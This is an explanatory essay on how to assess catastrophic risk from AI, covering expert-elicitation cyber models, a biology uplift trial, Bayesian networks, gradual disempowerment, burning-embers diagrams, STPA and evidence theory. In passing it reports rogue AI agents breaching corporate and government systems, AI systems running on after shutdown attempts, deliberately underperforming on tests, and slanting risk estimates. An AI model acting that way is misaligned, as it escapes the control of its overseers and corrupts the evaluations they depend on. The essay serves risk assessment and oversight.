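Experts then connected the test results to the factors. They estimated how likely a gang with full access to an AI would be to complete a particular step of the attack, given the hardest task that the AI could reliably do. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They discussed their reasons in a group and then answered again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a long-established way of collecting expert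 judgements. It is slow because one scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty requires 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. To cover more scenarios, it also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

In the last step, a computer turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution for every factor. It picked an expert at random, drew one value for each factor from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Unlike the simulation in "Dissolving AI Risk", this one never mixed different experts' answers in a single calculation. The result is a distribution of yearly damage, from which an assessor can read the chance that damage exceeds, say, $1 billion.

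### What the cyber models found

With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both tests. In some scenarios AI raised expected damage mainly by increasing the number of attackers, and in others by making each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

These results are weaker than they look. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Claude estimated the rest, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. The team had selected scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so an increase in most of them is unsurprising. The largest increase was for phishing, although neither test measures skill at deceiving people.

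The two decreases, in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, may be partly artefacts. The simulated experts thought AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the mean as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

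Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $19.5 million, with a mean of $4 million. If an estimator thinks AI raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.6 million to $3 million, the mean falls to $1.4 million. The expected damage in the model then falls by almost two-thirds, even though the estimator believes AI makes a typical attack worse.

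For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues had estimates from both human experts and the language model. The two sets of probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the risk model multiplied the estimates together. As a result, the increase in total risk implied by the human experts' figures could be more than ten times the increase implied by the language model's.

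The human experts also disagreed with one another, mostly about quantities, and they disagreed more on harder tasks. An expert whose view is far from the group's should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. The models are more useful for directing research. Experts disagree much more about how many groups would attack and how much damage they would do than about whether each step of an attack would succeed, so a government could learn more from studying criminals' incentives than from another test of hacking skill.

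The hypothetical AI may also now be the more relevant case. In the simulated experts' assessment of attacks on large infrastructure, 2025 systems could give little help with sophisticated exploits, but a system able to master the tests could probably help. OpenAI's Astra has since shown that it can build such exploits.

### A trial with novices

There have been far fewer biological attacks than cyberattacks, so a baseline is harder to estimate. But researchers can measure how much AI helps with some of the steps in an attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About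 half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

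The researchers therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

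Before the results were known, biologists, other specialists and superforecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. The results don't rule out the forecasters' expectation that AI roughly doubles the success rate, but the forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with its help. SaferAI's method depends on judgements like these from similar people.

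An actual attacker would face different conditions. The participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they were novices at both biology and using AI. Models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences, and they were unlikely to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, and newer models or more skilled users may well do better.

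### From one ratio to a yearly rate

An invented example shows what an assessor can do with this measurement. Suppose 100 groups in the world might want to make a biological weapon. Each year 2% of them try, and 1% of attempts succeed without AI. The expected number of attacks is

100 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year,

or one every 50 years. The assessor now wants to include AI, and rounds the trial's estimate to 1.4.

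If AI makes the project as a whole 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the rate rises to 0.028 a year, or one attack every 36 years. But the trial's estimate was for a single task. If an attack requires five tasks and AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, given success at the ones before, the rate is

0.02 × 1.4⁵ ≈ 0.11,

or one attack every nine years.

| How the uplift applies | Uplift of 0.74 | Uplift of 1.4 | Uplift of 2.62 |
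|---|---|---|---|
| Once, to the whole project | 0.015 a year | 0.028 a year | 0.052 a year |
| To each of five tasks | 0.004 a year | 0.11 a year | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because it would require 123% of attempts to succeed. Even at the central estimate, the choice between the two structures changes the answer by a factor of 3.8. If the uplift applies once, moving from one end of the trial's interval to the other changes the answer by a factor of 3.5. An assessor who reported only the statistical interval would therefore omit a larger source of uncertainty.

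The structure can also change which protective measure looks best. Suppose a government can pay for either checks on orders of laboratory materials, which stop half of all attempts, or filters that cut AI's uplift from 40% to 20%. If the uplift applies once, the checks lower the rate from 0.028 to 0.014 and the filters lower it only to 0.024. If the uplift applies to every task, the checks lower the rate from 0.108 to 0.054 and the filters lower it to 0.050, so the filters are slightly better. An error in the baseline has little effect on a comparison of weak points, but an error about how the steps combine can reverse it.

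Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they rank the measures in the same order, which may matter more than whether their totals agree. Here the models rank the measures differently, so the assessor should look for evidence about compounding, and the trial provides some. For completing all three central tasks, the researchers' statistical model gives an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Compounding 1.4 over three tasks would give 2.74, which is above that interval. One reason may be that easier tasks leave little room for improvement. More than half of the internet group kept cells alive and growing, so AI could not have doubled that success rate. For novices using the AI models of 2025, the evidence favours the lower rate and the checks on orders.

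None of this covers AI's effect on how many groups try, which a laboratory trial with paid volunteers can't measure. If the prospect of help from AI raised the share that try each year from 2% to 4%, every figure in the table would double.

### Networks and bands

A Bayesian network is one way to make such assumptions explicit. It is a diagram in which each point represents something uncertain and each arrow represents an influence. Each point has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Given new evidence about one point, a computer can update the probabilities of the others.

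Imagine that testers report that an AI system is no help with either of two steps in an attack. There is a 10% chance that they failed to draw out its real abilities. If the report is right, attackers complete each step 10% of the time, and if it is wrong, 50% of the time. Each step then has a 14% chance of success. Multiplying 14% by itself gives about 2% for both steps, but the network gives

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 3.4%,

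because a mistake in the testing would affect both steps at once. If investigators later find that attackers have completed the first step, the probability that the testers missed something rises from 10% to 36%, and the chance of success at the second step rises from 14% to 24%.

SaferAI's models are simple networks in which the chance of each step depends on a test score and on success at the previous step. They leave out some likely links, such as easier attacks attracting more attackers. Murray and colleagues also assume that the test scores are right. They expect that the possibility of tests missing some abilities, for example because an AI system deliberately performs badly, would outweigh every other uncertainty in the models if it were included.

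An earlier proposal for regulatory limits, by Jackson and some of the same colleagues, uses a larger network. It covers a whole type of threat, including the defences against it, whereas SaferAI's models follow particular attacks in detail. The larger network suits a regulator who needs to know whether a risk has crossed a limit, while SaferAI's models are better for finding the step at which a defence would help most.

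Large networks are hard to fill in. A point with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modeling attackers and defenders who adapt to each other.

Wisakanto and colleagues take a coarser approach because they think precise probabilities make little sense for events without historical data. Assessors place each risk in a band for likelihood and another for severity. The bands span orders of magnitude, and assessors must write down their evidence and assumptions. According to Murray and colleagues, an assessor calculates the likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The likelihood and severity together determine where the risk falls on a ten-level scale.

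Readers are unlikely to mistake a band for a measurement. If one band runs from 0.01 to 0.1 attacks a year, the invented pathway stays inside it at both 0.02 and 0.028, so the assessor doesn't have to defend a difference that the evidence can't support. At 0.11 it falls just inside the next band, which shows the assessor that the assumption about compounding matters. But a rise from 0.011 to 0.099 would leave the rating the same, even though attacks would be nine times as frequent.

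Imprecision also grows when assessors multiply probabilities. If they know each of three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the product could fall anywhere within a 1,000-fold range. Bands therefore work well for sorting many risks quickly and finding those that deserve a detailed model, but they are too coarse to show whether a safeguard that cuts a risk by a third is worth its cost.

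### The limits of these estimates

Jackson and colleagues based their 2026 paper on a workshop with 22 experts. The most basic problem it raises is that nobody can check the models against the catastrophes they describe, which is also true of extinction forecasts. Assessors can vary the inputs to see which ones change the answer, and they can test parts of a model against experiments. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions for trials of AI assistance before the results come in. This could be valuable, since the forecasts for the novice trial exposed an error that discussion among the experts had not revealed.

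Even the baseline is becoming harder to establish, because records of software flaws and attacks seldom mention whether AI played a part, and as criminals come to use AI routinely, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare with. Estimates also go out of date. The workshop's participants thought assessors should record the evidence behind each assumption and revise a model whenever something important changes, such as when a much more capable AI system is released, as well as on fixed dates.

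Also, very few people understand both AI and a field such as virology well enough to make the estimates. Good general forecasters might fill some of the gap, but nobody knows whether their skill carries over to questions as technical as how much an AI system helps with one step of an attack.

Language models are cheaper than human experts and don't tire, and Jackson and colleagues found strong interest in using them. Their estimates are often consistent and plausible but may still be inaccurate. Five simulated experts that all run on Claude may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Using language models is also circular, because an AI system is helping to judge how dangerous AI systems are. A more capable system might detect what the estimates are for and slant its answers. Jackson and colleagues favour combining such estimates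 with human judgement and checking them against outside evidence wherever possible.

Some participants thought AI companies should produce the first version of the model and outside evaluators should be free to challenge or extend it. An organization that helps a company build its model shouldn't later audit it. Publishing every detail could help attackers, so the participants suggested releasing general findings widely and sharing the sensitive parts only with trusted technical bodies.

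The last difficulty is that nine scenarios cover only a small part of all possible cyberattacks, and unprecedented attacks are the most likely to be missing. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage. They would have liked to estimate total risk but gave up breadth to make each scenario detailed enough to quantify. The sum of such models is therefore better read as a lower bound. A lower bound can justify a safeguard that is worth its cost against the modelled attacks alone, but it can't show that an AI system is safe. SaferAI also doesn't claim that its method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as labour market disruption, which involve no attackers to count and no attempts that succeed or fail.

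## Assessing hazards that have no clear event

Diffuse hazards, such as the gradual handover of authority to AI systems, need different methods from hazards with a clear event. An assessor therefore has to identify the kind of hazard before choosing a method, and the clarity test helps with this.

### Three hazards and the clarity test

A question passes the test if a clairvoyant, who knows every fact about the future, could answer it without asking for a definition. The question of whether a major AI-enabled terrorist attack will happen comes close to passing. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines such an incident by the same thresholds as California's law: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The clairvoyant could count the casualties and add up the damage. She would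 need a definition only for "AI-enabled", because attackers might ask a chatbot for a recipe and then use one from a book. The question passes if it specifies that the attackers followed an AI model's advice in at least one step.

Whether an event counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Harvard Gazette reports that rogue agents from four AI companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. The clairvoyant would know everything each agent did, but she couldn't say whether the companies had lost control. Some people would count any unauthorized break-in, while others would count only a system that its developer can't switch off. She could answer a narrower question, such as whether an AI system will run for 30 days on outside computers after its developer has tried to shut it down. But a system could do that without hurting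 anyone, and an AI takeover might not involve it at all.

Gradual disempowerment fails the test. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes." Even if the clairvoyant knew how every vote, purchase and government decision in 2050 would come about, she would still have to ask how much influence counts as meaningful.

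A hazard that fails the test can still be real. Nobody can name the day a lake became polluted, but a chemist can measure the phosphorus in it and an ecologist can count the fish. Assessors can also replace the vague question with a precise one, such as whether wages will make up less than 30% of American national income in 2045. The clairvoyant could answer that, but her answer wouldn't settle whether people had lost their political influence, because people with low wages might still have a great deal of it.

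### How people could lose influence gradually

Economies and states serve people fairly well today, and Kulveit and colleagues think this is mainly because they need people. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Citizens also steer economies and states deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts.

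If AI takes over this work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike doesn't threaten a company that can do without the strikers. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as governments with large oil revenues can often ignore theirs. Automated weapons might also fire on a crowd when soldiers could have refused to.

This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to faster rivals, and countries fear falling behind one another. AI companies can also use their profits to lobby for rules that favour more automation. Some remedies only replace one problem with another. For instance, if a government supports people who have lost their jobs, they then depend on the state just when it needs them less.

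In the milder version of this future, people remain prosperous but have little say in the direction of the economy or the state. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different process, which she calls accumulative risk. Many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. In her 2040 scenario, years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations have weakened society. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

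In her scenario, the collapse happens at a definite time, unlike gradual disempowerment, but an assessor who studied only the cyberattack would miss most of the risk. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 5% a year. If a healthy society would fail to recover from one attack in 1,000, the yearly chance of collapse is 0.005%. If a weakened society would fail to recover from one in ten, the yearly chance is 0.5%, a hundred times higher, even though an attack is no more likely.

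### Objections to both accounts

Past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but most of the disrupted economies recovered, so it doesn't support the claim that the damage would be permanent.

People might also keep their influence by owning the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its head start in wealth. This shows that owning the main assets of the old economy isn't enough to keep power in a new one. Shareholders in AI companies would be in a better position than the landowners, but most people own few shares or none.

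Jedlička (2026) makes the most thorough objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that both accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it, so society in them moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. Customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs might organize against it before it does. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI. Such a break could slow the technology or reverse its spread, but it could also bring serious conflict, so he isn't predicting a safe outcome.

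Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and argue that companies and states would use their growing power to overcome it. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. But neither explains when resistance would succeed, which an assessor needs to know.

The events of 2026 partly support Jedlička. The Harvard Gazette reported that after the break-ins, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged a slowdown, and OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models. But they were reacting to incidents that everyone could see. A slow loss of influence may provoke much less resistance because it produces no such incidents.

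### Setting a threshold of harm

One way to make a gradual harm countable is to decide how much damage counts as a catastrophe, and then ask experts how likely that much damage is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this for 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to the loss of human agency. (This is the study behind MIT's finding about 18 of 24 risks.)

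A Delphi study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would add safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. After each round, they saw the other experts' answers and reasons and could change their own answers.

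The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | No added safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
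| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

It is tempting to add these up, but the categories overlap. If a company rushes out a model that then helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, the attack could count under competitive races, dangerous capabilities and weapons. The probability of at least one catastrophe must be at least 21.5%, the highest figure in the table. If all 24 risks were independent, it would be at least

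1 − 0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%,

since the experts gave 18 of them at least 10% and the other six at least 5%. The study's figures are compatible with anything from 21.5% to 100%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

The overlap also makes it hard to tell what causes the harm. A government that wants to prevent the terrorist attack needs to know whether to slow the race, restrict the model or guard the laboratories. The experts may have had different routes to catastrophe in mind even when they gave the same risk the same probability.

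The thresholds for deaths and financial loss are also not equivalent. Even at $1 million a life, a million deaths would be a loss of $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. A loss of $50 billion falls between two levels, because "severe" financial harm ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" harm begins at $100 billion.

For gradual hazards, the method still has most of the original difficulty, because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts found it easier to picture security disasters than slow social change, and a five-year limit excludes anything that takes longer. The experts also specialized in AI risk, and some had volunteered, so they may have been more worried than most.

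Comparing the two scenarios is more useful. Experts gave concentration of power and competitive races similar probabilities without safeguards, but estimated that safeguards would cut the probability for races by more than half and the probability for concentration of power by only about 40%. This suggests that they think ordinary safeguards would do less to stop a few companies or governments from gaining too much power, although they may have imagined different safeguards.

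### Tracking indicators

An assessor can watch the conditions that would lead to the harm instead of estimating the harm itself. She measures each condition regularly against a set of levels, which gives her its current level and its trend. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the proportion of popular content that people create. Their political indicators include the complexity of new laws and the role of AI in courts and security forces.

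Assessors should set the critical levels in advance, because an agency that lets AI make 40% of its decisions may sound alarming now but normal by the time it happens. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh says where these levels lie. Kasirzadeh suggests using historical precedents and a range of experts to set them, and revising them as society changes. Assessors should give reasons for each revision, or they could raise a critical level every time society approaches it.

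Many indicators are also ambiguous. A minister who uses AI to compare policies may have more influence than before, while one who signs whatever the AI proposes has almost none, yet a count of AI-assisted decisions would include both. If the government requires a person to approve every decision, an official can comply by approving one every ten seconds, which is too little time to review it.

### Burning embers

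Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem for over two decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses diagrams known as "burning embers". Each ember is a bar beside a scale of global warming. As the temperature rises, the bar typically changes from white through yellow and red to purple, which stand for undetectable, moderate, high and very high risk.

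To draw an ember, experts review the research on one kind of risk, such as damage to coral reefs, and agree on what each level of risk means. For the highest level, they consider whether the damage would last and whether people or nature could adapt. They then judge the temperatures at which the risk starts and finishes moving from one level to the next. They also rate their confidence in each transition, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. A public database by Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2024), described in *Climate change risks illustrated by the IPCC “burning embers”*, records each ember as a series of these transitions.

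Suppose experts judge with medium confidence that the risk to a coastal wetland begins to move from moderate to high at 1.4°C of warming and reaches high at 1.9°C. A planner who expects 1.6°C can place the risk partway between the two levels. She can start work on the wetland's defences without estimating the probability that it will "collapse", a term that would be very hard to define.

But different groups of experts may apply different standards. *IPCC review reveals climate impacts occur at lower temperatures than previously thought*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, describes the first standardized comparison of risk levels across the IPCC's reports. Over time, the experts had moved serious risks to lower temperatures. Jason Evans, who co-wrote the review, sees this as confirmation of what many researchers had sensed from new findings. But without a fixed procedure,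 it is hard to rule out that later experts were simply stricter, and the review recommended a consistent way of collecting their judgements.

AI has no equivalent of temperature, a single quantity that everyone can measure in the same units and that physically drives the harms of warming. Researchers have no agreed unit for AI capability, and its effects depend heavily on how people use it. But experts could draw embers for a single kind of institution, using the share of decisions it delegates to AI as the scale. They might find that courts reach a high level of risk at a much lower share than road maintenance departments do.

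### Judging vulnerability and recovery

For accumulative risk, the condition of society may matter more than the particular shock. An assessor can therefore ask who depends on AI, how badly they would suffer if it failed or worked against them, and how quickly they could recover. Casper similarly describes part of risk management as making bad incidents "more endurable".

Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about the first two. They defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure (how much an actor uses or depends on AI) and sensitivity (how much harm the actor would suffer). On a five-point scale, AI users and members of the public scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while the companies that supply computing power and data mostly scored 2. The most vulnerable sectors were information, finance and national security. Experts agreed most about the extremes, reaching consensus on 81%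 of the cases they rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable".

These ratings don't include how long recovery would take. Two hospitals might use the same AI system to read scans, but one still has radiologists who regularly work without it, and the other has dismissed them. If the system failed, exposure and immediate harm would be the same at both. The first hospital could resume work the next day, while the second might have to send patients elsewhere for months. The assessor can check this by asking each hospital to switch the system off for a day.

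The method's weakness is that it doesn't show how likely a failure is. Almost every institution is vulnerable to something, and no government could afford to protect them all against every possible shock. The method works best for measures that help with many different shocks, such as keeping trained staff.

### Looking for unsafe control

Chin recommends system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, for risks that don't follow a simple chain of events. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for complex systems such as aircraft. Its premise is that an accident can happen without any part breaking, if the people and devices in control don't keep the system within safe limits. An analyst works through four steps:

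1. She lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. She draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the instructions they give and the information they get back.
3. For each instruction, she works out when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. She looks for reasons why this might happen and writes requirements to prevent it.

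At a benefits agency, for example, an AI system might recommend whether to pay each claim, and an official approves or overrules it. The loss to prevent is people wrongly going without income. The dangerous omission is the official's failure to overrule a wrong recommendation, which might happen because her only information about the claim is a summary written by the AI she is supposed to check. The analyst would require the agency to show her the original documents. A search for broken parts could miss this problem, because the software runs as designed and the official follows the rules.

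The analyst ends up with a list of dangerous conditions and requirements but no probabilities. She may find fifty such conditions without learning which to fix first, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. She also needs to know who controls what, which an organization chart can show her for an agency but not for a culture, because nobody controls a culture. Her requirements are useful only if someone in charge wants to enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will lose their reasons to do so.

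### A worked example

The benefits agency example also shows how to combine these methods, here with invented figures. The hazard is that officials remain responsible for decisions on paper but no longer influence them. Before the agency introduces the AI system, an assessor chooses three indicators and sets levels of concern for each.

| Indicator | Low | Moderate | High | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
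| Decisions that no official reviews | Under 20% | 20–60% | Over 60% | 15% | 55% |
| Planted errors that reviewing officials catch | Over 80% | 50–80% | Under 50% | 85% | 45% |
| Test cases that follow a new rule after a month | Over 95% | 80–95% | Under 80% | 98% | 97% |

The second indicator is how many wrong recommendations officials catch when auditors secretly insert them. If officials rarely overrule the AI, auditors can use this count to tell whether the AI is rarely wrong or the officials have stopped checking. The third indicator is whether elected ministers can still change the rules and have the system follow them.

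The first two indicators are more worrying together than separately. If the AI's errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed cases, the share that officials correct is

Year 1: 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

Year 3: 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20%.

So in the third year, four out of five of the AI's errors go uncorrected. The share would be lower if the agency sent officials the cases the AI was most likely to get wrong.

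Next, the assessor judges whether the agency could reverse the change. It needs 2,000 experienced caseworkers to run without AI and has 600 left. If each can train one new person a year, and the newcomers don't train others, recovery would take

(2,000 − 600) ÷ 600 ≈ 2.3 years.

With only 200 experienced caseworkers, it would take nine years. The change is still reversible, but it becomes much harder to reverse as people leave.

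She judges the risk of officials losing influence over individual decisions to be high, even though the share of unreviewed decisions is still in the moderate band. The risk of ministers losing influence over the rules is low. She doesn't average the two, because ministers' control over the rules doesn't help someone whose claim the AI wrongly rejects. She advises the agency to keep at least 600 experienced caseworkers and give officials more time for each case. She would lower the high rating to moderate if officials caught more than half of the planted errors in two audits in a row. She would call the loss hard to reverse if the number of experienced caseworkers fell below 400, because recovery would then take over four years.

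One agency can't disempower a country, so to say anything about disempowerment on a national scale, the assessor would need similar results from courts, tax offices and the police. The assessor would also need evidence about whether the companies that supply the AI influence the rules for using it.

### Whether such an assessment can be wrong

A sceptic could object that no evidence would count against a verdict like this, because if officials appear to keep their influence, the assessor can reply that the loss is hidden or still to come. The theory of gradual disempowerment is open to this objection. Kulveit and colleagues think economic growth and apparent prosperity could mask the loss, so both a boom and a slump would fit the theory.

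The objection is sound against the prediction that humanity will gradually lose its influence, if it comes with no date or measure. It is much weaker against an assessment made of narrower predictions. For example, the assessor could predict that if the agency lets the AI decide more than half of all claims without review, officials will catch fewer than half of the planted errors within two years. The clairvoyant could say whether this prediction is correct, and an auditor could check it two years later.

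Drills can also test the proposed mechanism. If delegation erodes people's ability to take back control, agencies that delegate more should recover more slowly in drills than similar agencies that delegate less. If twenty agencies showed no such pattern after five years, assessors should have less confidence in the mechanism, at least for public administration. Jedlička's objection suggests instead that growing delegation will provoke enough opposition for some agencies to reverse it. Assessors could agree beforehand on how many reversals would count in his favour.

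The assessor's judgement also needs to be tested. Two teams could apply the same written levels to the same records without seeing each other's verdicts. If one team rates the risk high and the other rates it low, the verdict depends heavily on who makes it.

Permanence is the hardest part to test, because nobody can observe that a loss will last forever. As the nearest substitute, assessors can measure how long an institution takes to recover by repeating the drill every year.

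## Stating how much is not known

Two assessors can both put the chance of an attack at 10% even if one has ten years of records and the other has only a hunch. The fifth step of an assessment is to show how much evidence is behind each estimate. The Society for Risk Analysis (2015) suggests viewing risk assessment as a way to describe what people know and what they don't. For very rare events, that is a more realistic aim than accurate prediction.

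### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. A player has seen three of its faces. One has a star and two are blank. Asked about her chance of rolling a star, she could reasonably give any of three answers:

- 1/6, because she knows of only one face with a star.
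- 4/6, because she knows of only two faces without one.
- 1/3, because one of the three faces she has seen has a star.

The first two answers come from evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, here 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it, here 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, is her ignorance, which disappears if she looks at the other three faces. The third answer is an ordinary estimate, which assumes the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who heard only "1/3" couldn't tell this die from one with six visible faces and two stars.

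*Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists medicine, defence, risk analysis and climate change among the theory's applications, but Lohn had not yet seen anyone explore it for AI risk. He proposes describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one, [C, N, I], where C is her certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is her certainty that it won't, and I is her ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in a catastrophe is C, and the plausibility of one is C + I.

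Policymakers would still ask experts for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Asking both questions is useful because people often confuse the two. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra, it was claiming only that Astra could plausibly have one. The company did not have strong evidence for believing that it did until September, after Astra had broken into a hardened browser.

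### Turning ignorance back into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula

*p* = C ÷ (C + N).

This gives 1/3 for the die. It gives 25% both for an expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and for one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert thinks she knows everything relevant and puts the odds at three to one against a catastrophe. The second has almost no evidence either way. The plausibility of a catastrophe is 25% for the first and 99.7% for the second.

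The 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study could have a similar explanation. A triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the worried group's 25%. The two groups would see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but from the reasons participants gave, he expects that the worried group saw more evidence for a catastrophe.

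The formula fails in some simple cases. An expert who has modest evidence for a catastrophe, none against it, and much ignorance might give [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The formula turns this into 0.2 ÷ 0.2, or 100%. For someone who knows nothing, it gives zero divided by zero. It fails because it splits the ignorance in the same ratio as the evidence. That makes sense for the die if the player saw three faces at random. But researchers don't study AI at random, and those who look for dangers will mostly find evidence of danger.

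Splitting the ignorance evenly avoids the absurd 100% and gives 60%. But it also turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, so the second expert's 25% becomes 50% while the first expert's stays at 25%. The result also depends on how someone lists the outcomes. A person who knows nothing gives catastrophe 50% if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 75% if it is extinction, collapse, disempowerment and none of these. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives an engineering example in which an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that component A caused a failure and knows nothing about B or C, the only other possible causes. An even split gives B and C 35% each, which is more precise than the expert's knowledge supports.

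A more basic difficulty is that nobody can count the missing facts about AI the way the player can count the die's hidden faces. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have. An expert who answers 0.4%, as the triplet with 0.996 implies, would need to know a lot about the information she lacks.

High plausibility alone isn't a warning either. That same triplet makes catastrophe 99.7% plausible and the absence of a catastrophe 99.9% plausible. Lohn thinks alarmingly high plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy, but any claim that nobody has investigated is highly plausible in this sense. High plausibility gives a minister a good reason to fund research but a much weaker reason to fund an expensive safeguard.

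### Combining two experts

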